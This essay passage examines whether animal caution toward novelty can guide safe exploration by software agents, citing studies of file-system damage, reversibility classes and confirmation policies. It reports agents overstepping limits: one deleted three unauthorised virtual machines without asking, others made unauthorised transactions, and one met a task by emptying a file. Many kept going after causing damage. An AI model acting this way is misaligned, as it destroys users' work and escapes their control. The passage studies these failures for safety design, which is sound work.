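Novelty is hard to define for a software agent because a familiar command can have an unfamiliar effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary build command, which can secretly read the user's passwords or keys if the project includes malicious code. Conversely, an agent can delete a file in many ways, so blocking the usual delete command doesn't prevent deletion. A neophobic agent should therefore respond to unfamiliar effects, or to uncertainty about what it is acting on.

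OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. A user authorised an agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others and removed work from them without asking. It should have stopped when it couldn't find the names it was looking for.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) build a simple form of neophobia into their system. The system sorts an agent's actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and puts any action it doesn't recognise into the class with the most cautious handling.

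For a software agent, the equivalent of a mouse's refuge would be a saved state it can return to. But this saved state has to protect everything the agent might change, while the refuge only has to protect the mouse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's own beliefs can always be returned to an earlier state, because they are only data, but the outside world often can't. Waghmare and Sufi found in their experiments that restoring a saved file can also erase changes a colleague has made since. Nor does restoring a saved state make people forget a message they have read.

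An agent's equivalent of a short, cautious visit is an action that changes nothing or that the agent can undo, such as reading a file or trying a command on a copy. Being brief isn't enough to make an action safe, since a single command can wipe a drive in a second. The undo also needs testing. Waghmare and Sufi had classed saving a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as fully reversible, but the documented method of undoing the save did not restore everything when a merge of two versions was pending.

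Zhong and colleagues combined a refuge with reversible probing in a file system called YoloFS. It holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, shows what each command did, and lets the agent return to earlier versions. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, agents took the changes to be intended, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary file system (99%) and interrupted the user less often. YoloFS doesn't cover actions outside the file system, such as payments.

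### How often software agents cause lasting damage

Permanent damage is common among reported accidents. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the harmful cases where the outcome was known, 40% involved some loss that nobody could recover. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, whereas a mouse that gets hurt at least receives a pain signal. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm, because people are more likely to report bad accidents than uneventful work.

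Chen and colleagues tested four leading agents on 150 harmless requests. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm the researchers were looking for. In one task, the user asked for a script that would add one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file.

Those tasks were unusually likely to cause harm, because the researchers had altered ordinary requests until a weaker agent both completed the task and did damage. Human reviewers also judged only 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid. The results therefore show that a completed task can hide damage, but not that this happens in most ordinary tasks.

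Newer models do better on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Each task had a safe solution. The last two columns give the results when the model also had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
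|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy alone eliminated the older model's destructive actions in this test, so any caution borrowed from animals would have to be compared with asking for confirmation first. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere. Both models also still had problems with payments, with or without the policy.

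### Five tests for a borrowed mechanism

These objections suggest five requirements that a mechanism should meet before a designer relies on it:

1. Reliable behaviour. Independent groups have repeatedly found the behaviour in animals and know roughly when it disappears. A single striking experiment is not enough.
2. A written algorithm. A programmer who has never seen the animal could implement it from a description of its inputs, starting values, updates and effect on action. No step should depend on already knowing where the dangers in the test environment are.
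3. Causal evidence. In animals, blocking the proposed mechanism weakens the behaviour, and ideally activating it strengthens the behaviour. In an agent, removing only the borrowed part makes exploration less safe.
4. Success beyond the original task. The agent remains safe with new layouts and dangers without someone searching for new settings each time. For a method meant for physical robots, this includes at least one real machine.
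5. A gain over a tuned engineering baseline. The baseline gets the same information, practice and tuning effort. The comparison counts harm during all training, including practice, and checks that the agent still does its job.

Waghmare and Sufi's comparison shows why the baseline matters. They replayed recorded agent runs and checked when their system would have asked for permission. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, while a simple rule that asked before every change would have stopped 18. This advantage came entirely from treating web page visits as possible data leaks. When they treated those visits as ordinary reading, their system also stopped only 18. In harmless runs, it asked for permission at least as often as the simple rule.

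A method that fails only the causal test in animals may still be good engineering, but the biology then gives little reason to trust it. Even if a method passes all five tests, the designer still has to decide what the mechanism should protect and whose harm counts, and make sure the agent doesn't treat an authorised shutdown as an injury.
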